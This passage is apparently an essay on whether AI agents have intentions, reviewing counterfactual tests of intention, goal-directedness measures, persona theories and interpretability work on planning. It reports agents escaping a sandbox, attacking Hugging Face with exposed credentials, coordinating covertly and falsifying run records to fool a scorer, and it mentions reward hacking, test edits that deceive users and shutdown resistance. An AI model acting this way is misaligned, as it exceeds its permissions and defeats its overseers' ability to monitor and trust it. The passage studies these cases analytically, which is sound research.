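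Friedman and Duede would have researchers work in the opposite order, and they use an example from neuroscience to explain why. Weakly electric fish sense objects by producing an electric field, which they adjust when another fish's field interferes. Biologists mapped this response in detail by applying signals across the whole fish. They later watched the fish hunt and realised that such wide signals mostly came from communication, while prey produced narrow ones. When they tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede suggest varying the training and standing instructions, the prompt, the available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see.

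They do not claim that intentions are patterns of behaviour. They prefer to set aside the question of whether language models have mental states at all, and they think internal methods are useful once behaviour has shown what needs explaining. They also acknowledge that a model might behave differently when it detects that someone is watching. So besides collecting more behaviour, a researcher needs to know which change to make and what would follow from it if the agent had one intention rather than another.

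### What if it were going to happen anyway?

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose such a change in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Under their definition, an agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent if it also led to that outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were going to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she waters them intending to make them grow.

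The test separates intended outcomes from side effects. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were going to get the money anyway. So he intends to get the money and does not intend to destroy the car. Now suppose an agent edits a program's test and misleads the user into believing the program works. If the agent would have edited the test even if the user were going to believe that anyway, because it needed the pass, then it did not edit the test in order to deceive. This method gives an answer even when the means and the side effect are very closely connected, as long as we can make sense of one happening without the other.

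An agent also intends the means to its ends. A robot that fetches coffee has to get beans, work the espresso machine, and stop anyone from switching it off before it has finished. It intends each of these steps because it could skip any of them if the result were certain to happen without its help. The robot can intend to resist being switched off even though nobody gave it that aim.

Finally, what an agent intends depends on what it believes. In an old example that Ward and colleagues use, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle.

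### The formal condition

Ward and colleagues make the test exact with a causal diagram. The diagram contains chance events, a decision by the agent, and the utilities the agent is trying to maximise. A policy, $\pi$, is a rule that takes the agent from what it observes to what it does. A setting is one complete way in which the chance events could turn out. To test whether an agent following $\pi$ intended an outcome, one picks an alternative policy, $\hat{\pi}$, that it could have followed. One then picks a set of variables, $Y$, that includes the outcome in question, and a set of settings, $W$, in which to guarantee them. The condition is

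$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{Y_{\pi}|W}]$$

The left side is the total utility the agent expects from its actual policy, $\pi$. The right side is the total utility it would expect from the alternative, $\hat{\pi}$, if the variables in $Y$ still took the values they have under $\pi$ in the settings in $W$. If the right side is at least as large, securing those outcomes was enough reason to prefer $\pi$ to $\hat{\pi}$.

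The definition also requires that no smaller choice of variables or settings satisfy the condition. Suppose Alice gives money to charity because she wants to help people, look generous to her friends and get a tax deduction, and no single one of these would be enough to make her give. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list. If she were guaranteed all three benefits either way, keeping the money would be just as good as giving it. That would also be true if she were guaranteed the newsletters as well, but they aren't needed to satisfy the condition. The requirement therefore excludes them, and Alice intends only the three benefits.

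Their main example is a system that recommends videos. Half of its users prefer comedy and half prefer drama. Each user watches a video if it matches their taste or is addictive, and otherwise stops watching. The system gets a utility of 1 when the user watches and 0 when they don't. They suppose the system shows everyone addictive videos and compare that with the alternatives.

| Policy | Expected utility | Expected utility if drama lovers watch whatever happens |
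|---|---|---|
| Always addictive | 1 | 1 |
| Always comedy | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always drama | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Match each user's taste | 1 | 1 |

Showing everyone comedy loses the drama lovers, so it yields 0.5. If the drama lovers were guaranteed to watch, the comedy policy would yield 1, the same as the addictive policy. Without that guarantee it yields only 0.5, so the guarantee is minimal. The system therefore intends to get the drama lovers to watch by showing addictive videos. Comparing the addictive policy with "always drama" shows in the same way that the system also intends to get the comedy lovers to watch.

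In the last row of the table, matching each user's taste already yields 1 with no guarantee, so comparing the addictive policy with it reveals no intention. The condition requires only one alternative that reveals the intention, but someone has to decide which alternatives count as available to the agent. By the same reasoning, a system that matched each user's taste would also intend to get them to watch, so this version of the example does not distinguish the manipulative system from the helpful one. To do that, the diagram would need a separate variable for whether the user is hooked, and hooking the user would then count as an intended means of the addictive policy.

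Some users may fall asleep with the app still playing, which also counts as watching. The system does not intend this, because it would happen whichever video the system chose. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can intend only outcomes that its decision causes in its own model of the world. An earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner gives the opposite result in this example. It implies that the system intends the user to watch only in the case where the user falls asleep, because that is the best possible outcome for the system.

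### From what an agent does to what it intends

The first definition depends on the agent's beliefs and utilities, which nobody can directly observe in a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition that uses only behaviour. An observer guarantees an outcome in the agent's actual environment and sees whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and the guarantee is minimal, the agent intended the outcome.

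The two definitions provably agree for an agent that meets two conditions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning that it picks a policy with the highest expected utility however the environment changes. It must also depart from the alternative policy only when doing so gives it strictly more utility.

One half of the proof shows that if an agent switches to the alternative when the outcome is guaranteed, it intended that outcome. Guaranteeing the results of the original policy does not change that policy's value. If the agent had not intended the outcome, the original policy would still be strictly better than the alternative, and an optimal agent would not have switched. The other half shows that an agent that intended the outcome will switch when it is guaranteed. The alternative is then at least as good as the original policy. If it is better, an optimal agent must switch. If the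 two are equally good, an optimal agent could keep the original policy, but the condition about strict gains makes it switch.

In the recommender example, comedy and addictive videos both yield 1 once the drama lovers are certain to watch. A perfectly optimal system might therefore keep showing addictive videos, and an observer would wrongly conclude that it had never intended to get the drama lovers to watch. This problem doesn't arise when Alice waters her plants, because watering takes effort and she would be glad to stop if she no longer needed to. The behavioural test is most reliable when the action has a downside for the agent.

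Ward and colleagues illustrate the test with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far end, and the trained system learned to run there. Its behaviour in those levels is equally good evidence that it was after the coin or the end of the level. When Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues put the coin right in front of the system instead, it carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. Another system, trained with coins in many different places, changed course to collect the coin. Watching the two systems in the original levels for any length of time would not have revealed this difference.

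### Testing GPT-4

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed. They gave it a prompt, then added a sentence that guaranteed some outcome and checked whether the meaning of the reply changed. They did this only as a demonstration, using single exchanges, and did not take measurements.

In one example, a user who thinks they are having a heart attack asks GPT-4 whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells them to call the emergency number and not to try to treat themselves. When the user adds that an ambulance is already on the way, GPT-4 tells them to chew the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek medical help.

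In another test, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". Asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user suggested a banana, it agreed and stopped hinting. When the user suggested an apple instead, GPT-4 said that was a good choice but went on hinting at something yellow that monkeys love, so naming just any fruit was not enough to make it stop. In a further version, GPT-4 was also told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first steered the user towards "monkey", and once the user had said that word, it moved on to "banana", as one would expect of an agent that intends the means to its end.

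The test gives a strange result in a third case. A user asked GPT-4 to translate into English a French text with instructions for making C-4, an explosive, and GPT-4 translated it. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Its behaviour changed when the user's knowledge of how to make C-4 was guaranteed, so according to the test, GPT-4 had translated the text with the intention of teaching the user to make explosives.

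Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised at first what the instructions were for, just as Louis did not recognise his uncle. In that case, the added sentence corrected its misunderstanding, and it had never intended to teach anyone to make C-4. Or it may have known all along, but the explicit mention of C-4 changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. In that case, they say, it may have intended to instruct the user.

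The second explanation includes an unnecessary concession. An agent can know that a translation will teach someone to make a bomb, and translate it only to be helpful, in which case the teaching is a foreseen side effect. The main problem is that the added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and revealed to GPT-4 what the text was about. A control would name C-4 in both versions of the request and have only one user claim to know the recipe already. If GPT-4 then refuses both, the guarantee doesn't explain the refusals. The ambulance case has a milder form of the same problem, because news of an ambulance also changes the best medical advice.

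More careful wording would fix many such cases, but it can't remove the difficulty entirely, because a model's reply depends both on how the model interprets the situation and on what it is aiming at. An observer who sees only that the reply changed could attribute this to a change in either one. More experiments will rule out particular combinations of interpretation and aim, but each new prompt adds uncertainty about how the model understood it.

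### Not trying, or not able?

The theorem also requires an agent that does as well as possible in every environment. Ward and colleagues argued that GPT-4 came close enough, because it adapted to a wide range of tasks. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found evidence that models fall short. They examined how fully models use their abilities to pursue a given goal. Success at the task is a poor measure of this, since a strong model using only part of its ability may still outperform a weak model using all of its own.

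They therefore compared each model with itself. Their measure is

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{random score}}{\text{best score its abilities allow} - \text{random score}}$$

A model's goal-directedness is 1 if it makes full use of its abilities and 0 if it does no better than chance. In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but every measurement was off by a random amount, typically about a tenth of the block's height. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of a single block when that was its only task. From this they simulated how tall its towers would be if it measured as carefully while building. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average.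 If a model's measuring skill would allow an average of 17 centimetres and its towers average 16, its goal-directedness is 0.5.

In other tasks, models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build such towers while the software occasionally replaced their actions with random ones and interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, although no task involved more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. A typical failure was taking too few measurements. Models that measured a block many times when asked only for its height took fewer measurements when they needed the height to build something. Prompts urging them to try hard helped only somewhat.

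Those models are now far behind the best, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. The distinction still matters for anyone who infers intentions from behaviour. If an agent fails to change course when an outcome is guaranteed, it may never have intended the outcome, or it may have intended it and not bothered to check whether it still needed to act. Measuring the agent's abilities separately helps to distinguish these cases. But the agent is scored against a goal given in the prompt, so a low score does not show whether it pursued that goal half-heartedly or used all its abilities to pursue another.

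### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to exploit a known software flaw and prove it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data, called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran without some of the usual safeguards, so that the tests would show their full abilities, and had no direct internet access. They found they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages. They then exploited a flaw in the store to get online, where they found exposed login details and used them against Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release.

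OpenAI calls the actions "unintended", meaning that OpenAI did not intend them, but it also says that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". The tasks the agents had trouble with fit this reading. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one case, an agent told to recreate a software library without seeing it found a way to reach the hidden original and copied it into its answer.

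METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and not to steal the answers. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked on the investigation at OpenAI for six days. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, and about 1,300 records of individual runs that included the agents' written reasoning. By their count, some 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of those joined the attack.

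Their account of the hours before the attack explains why. The agents had quickly worked out how to generate the correct flag for any exercise, but they believed that the scorer would also read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Much of their work on the message board was on making stolen flags look legitimate, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of it.

This is close to the test that Ward and colleagues describe, although nobody set it up on purpose. The correct flags were available to the agents whether or not they attacked Hugging Face, and they attacked it anyway, so they cannot have done it to get the flags. That counts against the simplest version of OpenAI's reading, but not every version. An agent that already had a flag would still have had a reason to steal a worked solution showing the intended route to it, because it could have used the solution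 to satisfy the scorer.

The case also shows that agents' actions can be hard to interpret without knowing what the agents believed. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to get past, and the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags. An observer who knew how the scorer really worked, and saw only the agents' actions, would have found the attack pointless. The attack makes sense only given the agents' mistaken beliefs about the scorer, which the investigators learned about from the agents' messages and written reasoning. Philosophers who hold this view can count such writing as behaviour, but the agents had some reason to falsify it and researched ways of doing so. In about 7% of the run records METR examined, an agent had falsified some entries to make it look as though it had run a different command. All the falsification METR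 saw was small in scale.

Some agents took part in experiments that put their own exercises at risk to get information for the others. An observer who assumed that each agent pursued only its own score would not have predicted this. A shared aim could explain it, and the pattern view allows for one, since a group's behaviour can also have a pattern. The agents on the board divided up the work, and one of them handed out hundreds of assignments. But some of the agents that appeared to make sacrifices may have believed they had little left to lose, because they had already seen the flag obtained by the forbidden route and thought the scorer would disqualify them for it.

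People outside the investigation argued about whether to use such language at all. Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, describes the dispute that followed when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote of secret AI "civilizations". Anil Seth, who studies consciousness, called the account "dangerously misleading". Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, warned that too little anthropomorphism is also dangerous, because people who see these systems as mere tools will expect them to be more passive than they are. Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, objects that intentional readings of model behaviour dominate the AI industry's rhetoric.

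The pattern view sorts the vocabulary that both sides are arguing about by whether it helps predict what the agents would do next. Saying that they were giddy with excitement, as some accounts did, helps little. Saying that they were trying to find out how the scorer worked does help, and it could turn out to be false. Suppose that similar agents learned, from a source they trusted, that Hugging Face held no solutions to their exercises but might hold the scorer's code. They would still attack if METR is right about what they were after, but would look elsewhere if they were after solutions.

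## The view that the intentions belong to a character the model plays, or to no one

Even if an agent's behaviour is best explained as the pursuit of some aim, the aim might belong to a character whose words the model is producing, rather than to the model. Readers of a detective novel can often accurately predict what the murderer will do next by working out what the murderer wants, but they don't conclude that the novelist wants anyone dead. Some philosophers go further and think that a model's output expresses no one's intentions at all.

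### Working out who is writing

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, explains why a program that learned only to predict text might represent people's aims. People wrote most of that text, usually with some goal, and the rest of a document is easier to predict after working out what its author believes and wants. Andreas claims that models sometimes do this, imperfectly, and that the inferred beliefs and goals then shape the text they produce, much as the author's own would have.

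Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another, and the rest believe both sets, even though they contradict each other. Each article lists ten statements that its author believes, without indicating which kind of author wrote it. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 such articles. Although the encyclopedia contradicts itself, about two-thirds of the articles the model produced could have come from an author of the first or second kind. A probe that read the model's activations at the fifth token of an article identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the model in its average state for the first kind of author, 89% of the statements it produced were ones that such an author believes.

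These authors have beliefs but no aims. Andreas looks for something closer to an aim in an experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. A single number inside the model tracked whether a reviewer was praising or complaining. It predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing it at one extreme or the other made the model write praise or complaints. This state both represents praise and causes the model to write it, so it is arguably directive. But the model has never used the products it reviews, and Andreas takes the intention to be that of a hypothetical reviewer. Andreas does allow that a model has goals while it imitates someone, in the same sense that software that plans a robot's movements has goals.

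### An improviser with no one behind the part

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a part. Its developers begin every conversation with a short text introducing a helpful assistant, and the model continues as such an assistant would. If the conversation starts to resemble a story about a rejected lover or a dangerous AI, the model may play that character instead, because its training text contains many such stories. On this view, when a chatbot threatens a user, the threat belongs to the character, as it would if an actor made it in a play.

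An actor usually learns the part beforehand, so Shanahan and colleagues think improvised theatre is a better comparison. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other asks yes-or-no questions to guess it. A chatbot can answer consistently without having picked an object. If the guesser gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. They think the model similarly keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than settling on one.

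If that is right, even the character the model plays lacks the commitment that Bratman considered essential to intention. But Shanahan and colleagues mention that the chatbot could easily fix this by writing the object down where the guesser cannot see it. Agents that reason in writing before they act routinely do something similar. The game is therefore much better evidence about a chatbot that answers directly than about an agent that has written itself a plan.

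The same account applies to deception. Suppose someone instructs a model to sell cars for more than they are worth. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To play a dishonest dealer well, the model has to mislead the first buyer about the age and the second about the mileage. On the pattern view, this pattern of behavior is an intention to deceive. Shanahan and colleagues accept that the pattern exists but attribute the intention to the dealer the model is playing. They say it is "role play all the way down", with no truer self underneath the dealer.

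They were writing mainly about models before the further training that turns them into products, and they were unsure how well their account would apply afterward. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, think that much of it still applies. On their account, a model first learns to portray many people and fictional characters, and further training then refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. The model is like an author, and the Assistant is like a character in the author's story. Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing goals to the author but freely attribute them to the Assistant, because doing so helps predict its behavior.

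Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its reasoning for it, a few words about taking care not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued by naming the goal as "making paperclips" and planning how to hide it. This would alarm anyone monitoring the model's written reasoning, but Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training gave Claude this goal. An AI that wants to make paperclips is a familiar character in writing about AI disasters, and the opening words called for a character with a secret. Somebody in that passage intends to hide something, but it would be rash to expect the same intention the next time anyone uses Claude.

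### Words without a speaker's intentions

More sceptical writers doubt that such words apply at all. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, imagines Alice asking her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda. Bob says it is Burundi because he understands that she wants to know and means to inform her. A simple chatbot gives the same answer without knowing that a person asked or will read the reply. Shanahan doesn't object to people casually saying that the chatbot "knows" the answer, just as they say that a phone thinks it is in the car park. But he warns that chatbots are so fluent that people forget they are speaking loosely.

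Many readers took this to mean that language models are only next-word predictors and could never have beliefs. Shanahan (2024) rejects that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* and says the point was about when words like "belief" are appropriate. These words originally applied to creatures that find things out and change what they do as a result. A chatbot that only converses cannot check whether a pot is full. The words fit better when a system can fetch web pages or run code, and better still when it controls a robot. They therefore fit a coding agent that runs the tests, reads the errors and tries something else better than they fit a chatbot that only converses.

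Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions. They think language models cannot have these intentions, given how they learn and process text, and that their outputs therefore mean nothing, however useful people find them. Suppose someone says that a bat is stuck in the window. She thinks it is an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to be talking about that. What she said still seems false, so her intention must have helped to fix its meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to language in general. Even whether "boot" means footwear or part of a car depends on which variety of English the speaker intends to speak.

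The argument's premise is that models lack intentions, and its conclusion is that their words lack meaning, so it gives no independent reason to accept the premise. It is also weaker when applied to tool calls than to sentences. When an agent issues a command to overwrite a file, the command's effect depends on the software that receives it, regardless of what anyone meant by it.

One can also deny that models have intentions while accepting that what they write has meaning. The psychologist Alison Gopnik and others have defended the view that a language model is like a library or a printing press, and passes on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend this view. If the wind blows a page about Shakespeare into a photocopier, the copy is still about Shakespeare, because it comes from words that someone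 meant. They argue that even a sentence nobody has written before can inherit its meaning, if the model reliably turns intelligible training text into intelligible output.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for the person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the reaction against the Terror. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no earlier text used it for him, so it can't have inherited that reference. They consider whether some other human intention could supply it:

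- The people who rated the model's answers during training could have supplied it, but models without such training can probably do the task too.
- The model's makers might have intended its words to refer, but another team could build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are.
- The user might have intended the name to refer to whoever fitted the description, but the same prompt could turn up by chance in a stream of random text.
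- Readers might give the name its meaning. But if a frog evolved a croak that sounded like "rain" and croaked only before wet days, people could learn about the weather from it, and the frog would still not be speaking English.

It would be much simpler if GPT-4 intended the name to refer to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald count this simplicity as some evidence that models have intentions, at least on the pattern view. They concede that one could instead deny that the invented names refer to anyone. Defenders of the character view could also say that the Assistant intended the reference. But then a merely fictional intention would have to fix what a real word refers to, and it is not obvious that it could.

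Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, tries to explain why it seems wrong both to say that a chatbot wants to tell us things and to say that it does not. ChatGPT told him that Honoré de Balzac married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. It could then work out where the bride was that day and which town an admirer should visit to see the site of the wedding. The practical way to predict these answers is to credit ChatGPT with a belief about where Balzac married. But people inform and warn one another because they have needs that others can help to meet, and Frankish can find no need that ChatGPT would meet by informing anyone. Yet without some desire, it would have no reason to say anything.

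Frankish bases his solution on an analogy with chess computers. The simplest assumption about a chess computer is that it just wants to play chess, since it does not play for fun or for company. Frankish proposes that a chatbot likewise wants only to play "the chat game", in which the player receives text and must give an informative, truthful, relevant and clear reply. Telling someone where Balzac married is a good move in this game. On this view, the chatbot has many beliefs but only one basic desire.

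Frankish argues that the same isn't true of people, because human speech is connected to a vast amount of other behaviour that the chat game would not explain. That is now true of agents as well. The agents that broke into Hugging Face wrote to one another and acted on what they read, and a wish to make good conversational moves would predict very little of this. Even if these agents wanted only to play a bigger game, in which the object is to get a task marked as complete, they could still intend to edit a test or mislead a user, because Frankish allows the player further desires that serve the main one.

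### The novelist and the murderer

Suppose a novelist is working out how a murderer in her book will poison his rival. She decides where he buys the poison, how he gets into the kitchen and what he tells the police, and she changes the plan whenever a step would not work. By the end she knows the plan in as much detail as he would, and it guides what she writes. She represents his intention to kill without intending to kill anyone herself.

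The intention to poison belongs to the murderer and not the novelist for two reasons. Her version of the plan produces only sentences about a poisoning, and she has beliefs and aims of her own, such as the belief that the victim does not exist and the aim of finishing the book. A model that writes a story about a programmer who secretly changes a test is in much the same position, at least in the first respect. A coding agent is not, because the text it writes includes the command that changes the file. It is like a novelist whose keyboard is connected to a real kitchen, so that every sentence about poison puts some in the soup. If she knew this and kept typing, nobody would accept that only the murderer intended the death. If she did not know, she would be poisoning someone by accident, so it also matters whether an agent takes its tools to be real.

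Shanahan and colleagues made part of this point in 2023, when they wrote that once a chatbot can send email or use a bank account, the difference between playing at acting for oneself and really doing so starts to look "a little moot". They were concerned about harm, because someone who has sent real money to a fraudster would take little comfort in learning that the fraudster was only a character. But tools also weaken the comparison with an actor. An actor playing Macbeth does not stab anyone, because he knows it is a play and does not want to hurt a colleague. Without that performer, there would only be someone with a dagger carrying out a plan to kill. Shanahan and colleagues say that a language model has no such performer. If they are right, nothing in the model separate from the character would stop it from carrying out a harmful plan.

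Some evidence about beliefs suggests a performer separate from the character. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical characters, including Charles Darwin, and used a probe that separates true statements from false ones. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in each character's voice, after which it answered questions about its identity in character 98% of the time. But the probe's scores for false statements that the character would have believed, such as that an invisible ether carries light, moved only about 5% of the way from its average for falsehoods to its average for truths. When challenged on such a statement, the model maintained it 14% of the time. Prompting alone also changed the model's answers far more than the probe's scores, although some other kinds of training changed both. Sturgeon and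 colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track how likely a statement is to appear in text, rather than belief.

So a model can speak for a character while keeping its own record of what is true. To hold back a character's plan, it would also need aims of its own. *ANIMASK* (2026) comes closer to testing for such aims by replaying stories in which characters face choices with consequences, to separate what the character's description contributes from what the model contributes. Across 40 stories and six models, the description determined who the character was, but the model determined how far the character would go. Where the two diverged, the model was more cautious than the description. This caution could come from the model's own aims restraining the character, or from a second character, the careful Assistant, influencing how the model plays the first. Caution in a story also may not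 carry over to the use of tools.

Marks and colleagues leave open whether anything besides the Assistant has aims, and describe two extremes. At one, the model has inscrutable purposes of its own and plays the Assistant only because that serves them. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. In their example, a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may not have known better, or may be using the number to send readers a coded message. Only the coded message would show that the words served a purpose other than portraying the character. An agent's false report that all tests pass could likewise be the Assistant's lie, the model's mistake, or part of the model's own scheme. A detector built to find the Assistant's intentions might miss such a scheme. If the model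 is more like an operating system, it has no scheme of its own, and the Assistant's intentions are the ones that control the tools.

### How long a part has to last

Some philosophers conclude that the Assistant is more than a role the model plays. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* quotes Chalmers's claim, from a debate on Twitter, that Claude "realizes" the assistant rather than role-playing it, meaning that Claude really has the states that make up that character. Jack Lindsey, a proponent of the persona selection model, replied with a transcript in which the model writes John F. Kennedy's side of a conversation and gives his birth year as 1917. It would be odd to say that the model had realized Kennedy, and it is not clear what makes the Assistant different.

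The difference may be persistence, since Kennedy lasts for one line and the Assistant is there in almost every conversation. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, attribute to Chalmers the idea that a model realizes a character if it never drops the character and always does what the character would do. How persistent a character has to be is an open question. *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, by Chalmers, makes only the modest claim that realized characters are "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and ties each one to a single thread of conversation. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends a bolder view, on which characters exist and have intentions, and their earlier mental states cause later ones. An agent that writes a plan, reads it back an hour later and follows it seems to have at least that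 kind of continuity.

Berger and Dung think the difference between playing a deceiver and being one matters in practice. A model that only plays a deceiver may stop when it changes character. It will also go only as far as such a character typically would, whereas a real deceiver with a far-reaching goal has reason to do whatever would achieve it. But the two are hard to tell apart, because a good enough performance looks like real deception in most situations. Looking inside the model may not help either, since a representation of the belief that a certain lie will work could reflect the model's own belief or that of the character it is playing.

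Researchers could test whether an intention belongs to a character by taking an agent that is hiding an edit to a test and giving it a different character partway through the task, while leaving its reasons for hiding the edit unchanged. If the new character openly reports the edit, the intention to hide it probably belonged to the old one. If one character after another hides the edit, it is much harder to say that the intention was only part of a role.

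## Whether an action is settled inside the model before it is taken

A detector can give advance warning of an intention, whoever it belongs to, only if something inside the model settles the action before the agent takes it. The best evidence that this can happen comes from the experiment on rhyming verse that Williams took to show planning but not commitment.

### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

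Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out whether it chose the rhyme before starting this line or only at the end, they trained a second network to imitate the model's computations using 30 million simpler units, called features. Many of these features respond to one recognisable concept. They then traced which features had contributed to the word "rabbit". Several were active at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for words that rhyme with it, including "rabbit" and "habit".

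This tracing describes the imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its findings on the model itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they also suppressed "habit" and added a feature for "green", the line tended to end in "green". The same change had no effect at any other token. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected either "rabbit" or "green", and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time.

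The earlier words changed too. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had promoted "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. In a poem that began with moonlight, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." So the state at the line break influenced both the last word and the words leading up to it, which is much of what a directive state has to do.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their imitation of the model may have lacked the right features. They also changed the plan by overwriting it rather than by giving the model a reason to choose another word. The experiment therefore shows that the state controls the line, but not that the model would have kept to its plan if a slightly better word had been available.

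### Information that a model does not use

Training a probe to predict a later word is much easier than doing experiments like these, but Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that successful prediction is not enough to show planning. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its output many steps ahead, although counting in twos takes no planning. Hanna and Ameisen require a planning state both to cause the later word, which they call forward planning, and to cause the model to write text that leads up to that word, which they call backward planning.

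One of Hanna and Ameisen's tests uses the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". It has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". In Qwen-3 14B, features for "accountant" were already active when the model chose "an", and switching them off made "an" less likely. The same model did less well with couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the second line ended in the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had.

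Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach a more positive conclusion from 23 models. They shifted the activations at the end of the first line by the average difference between activations for lines ending in two different sounds, and most models switched to the new rhyme about as reliably as they normally rhymed. When they then deleted the first line and the last word and had the model supply a last word again, it still tended to pick the new rhyme, so the words just before the rhyme must have prepared for it. This may be compatible with what Hanna and Ameisen found, because a phrase like "bathed in a golden" makes "light" likely even if the model did not build the rest of the line around that word.

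In most of the 23 models, the change worked well only at the last word of the first line and did little at the line break. The model has to look back at that word to determine the rhyme, so changing the activations there may be more like editing the first line than changing a plan for the second.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) probed the largest model they studied from each of three families. In all three, a probe at the line break identified the coming rhyme much better than probes at later words. They then replaced the activations at the line break with activations from a poem that had a different rhyme. This switched up to 63% of lines to the other rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, but almost none in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which attended back to the rhyming word instead. Only Gemma-3-27B was using the information that the probe had found at the line break.

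### Deciding to use a tool

For agents, the more important choices are about tools. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether a model would call a tool, using activations from just before the model began its written reasoning. The probes had an AUROC above 0.9 for both small models tested, on both sets of requests. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

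Adding or subtracting the average difference between tool and no-tool cases reversed the model's decision about whether to use a tool in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the requests. A direction taken from an unrelated task did not reverse any decisions. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool available set the volume. The model normally explained that it could not play songs, but with the added direction it set the volume to 100.

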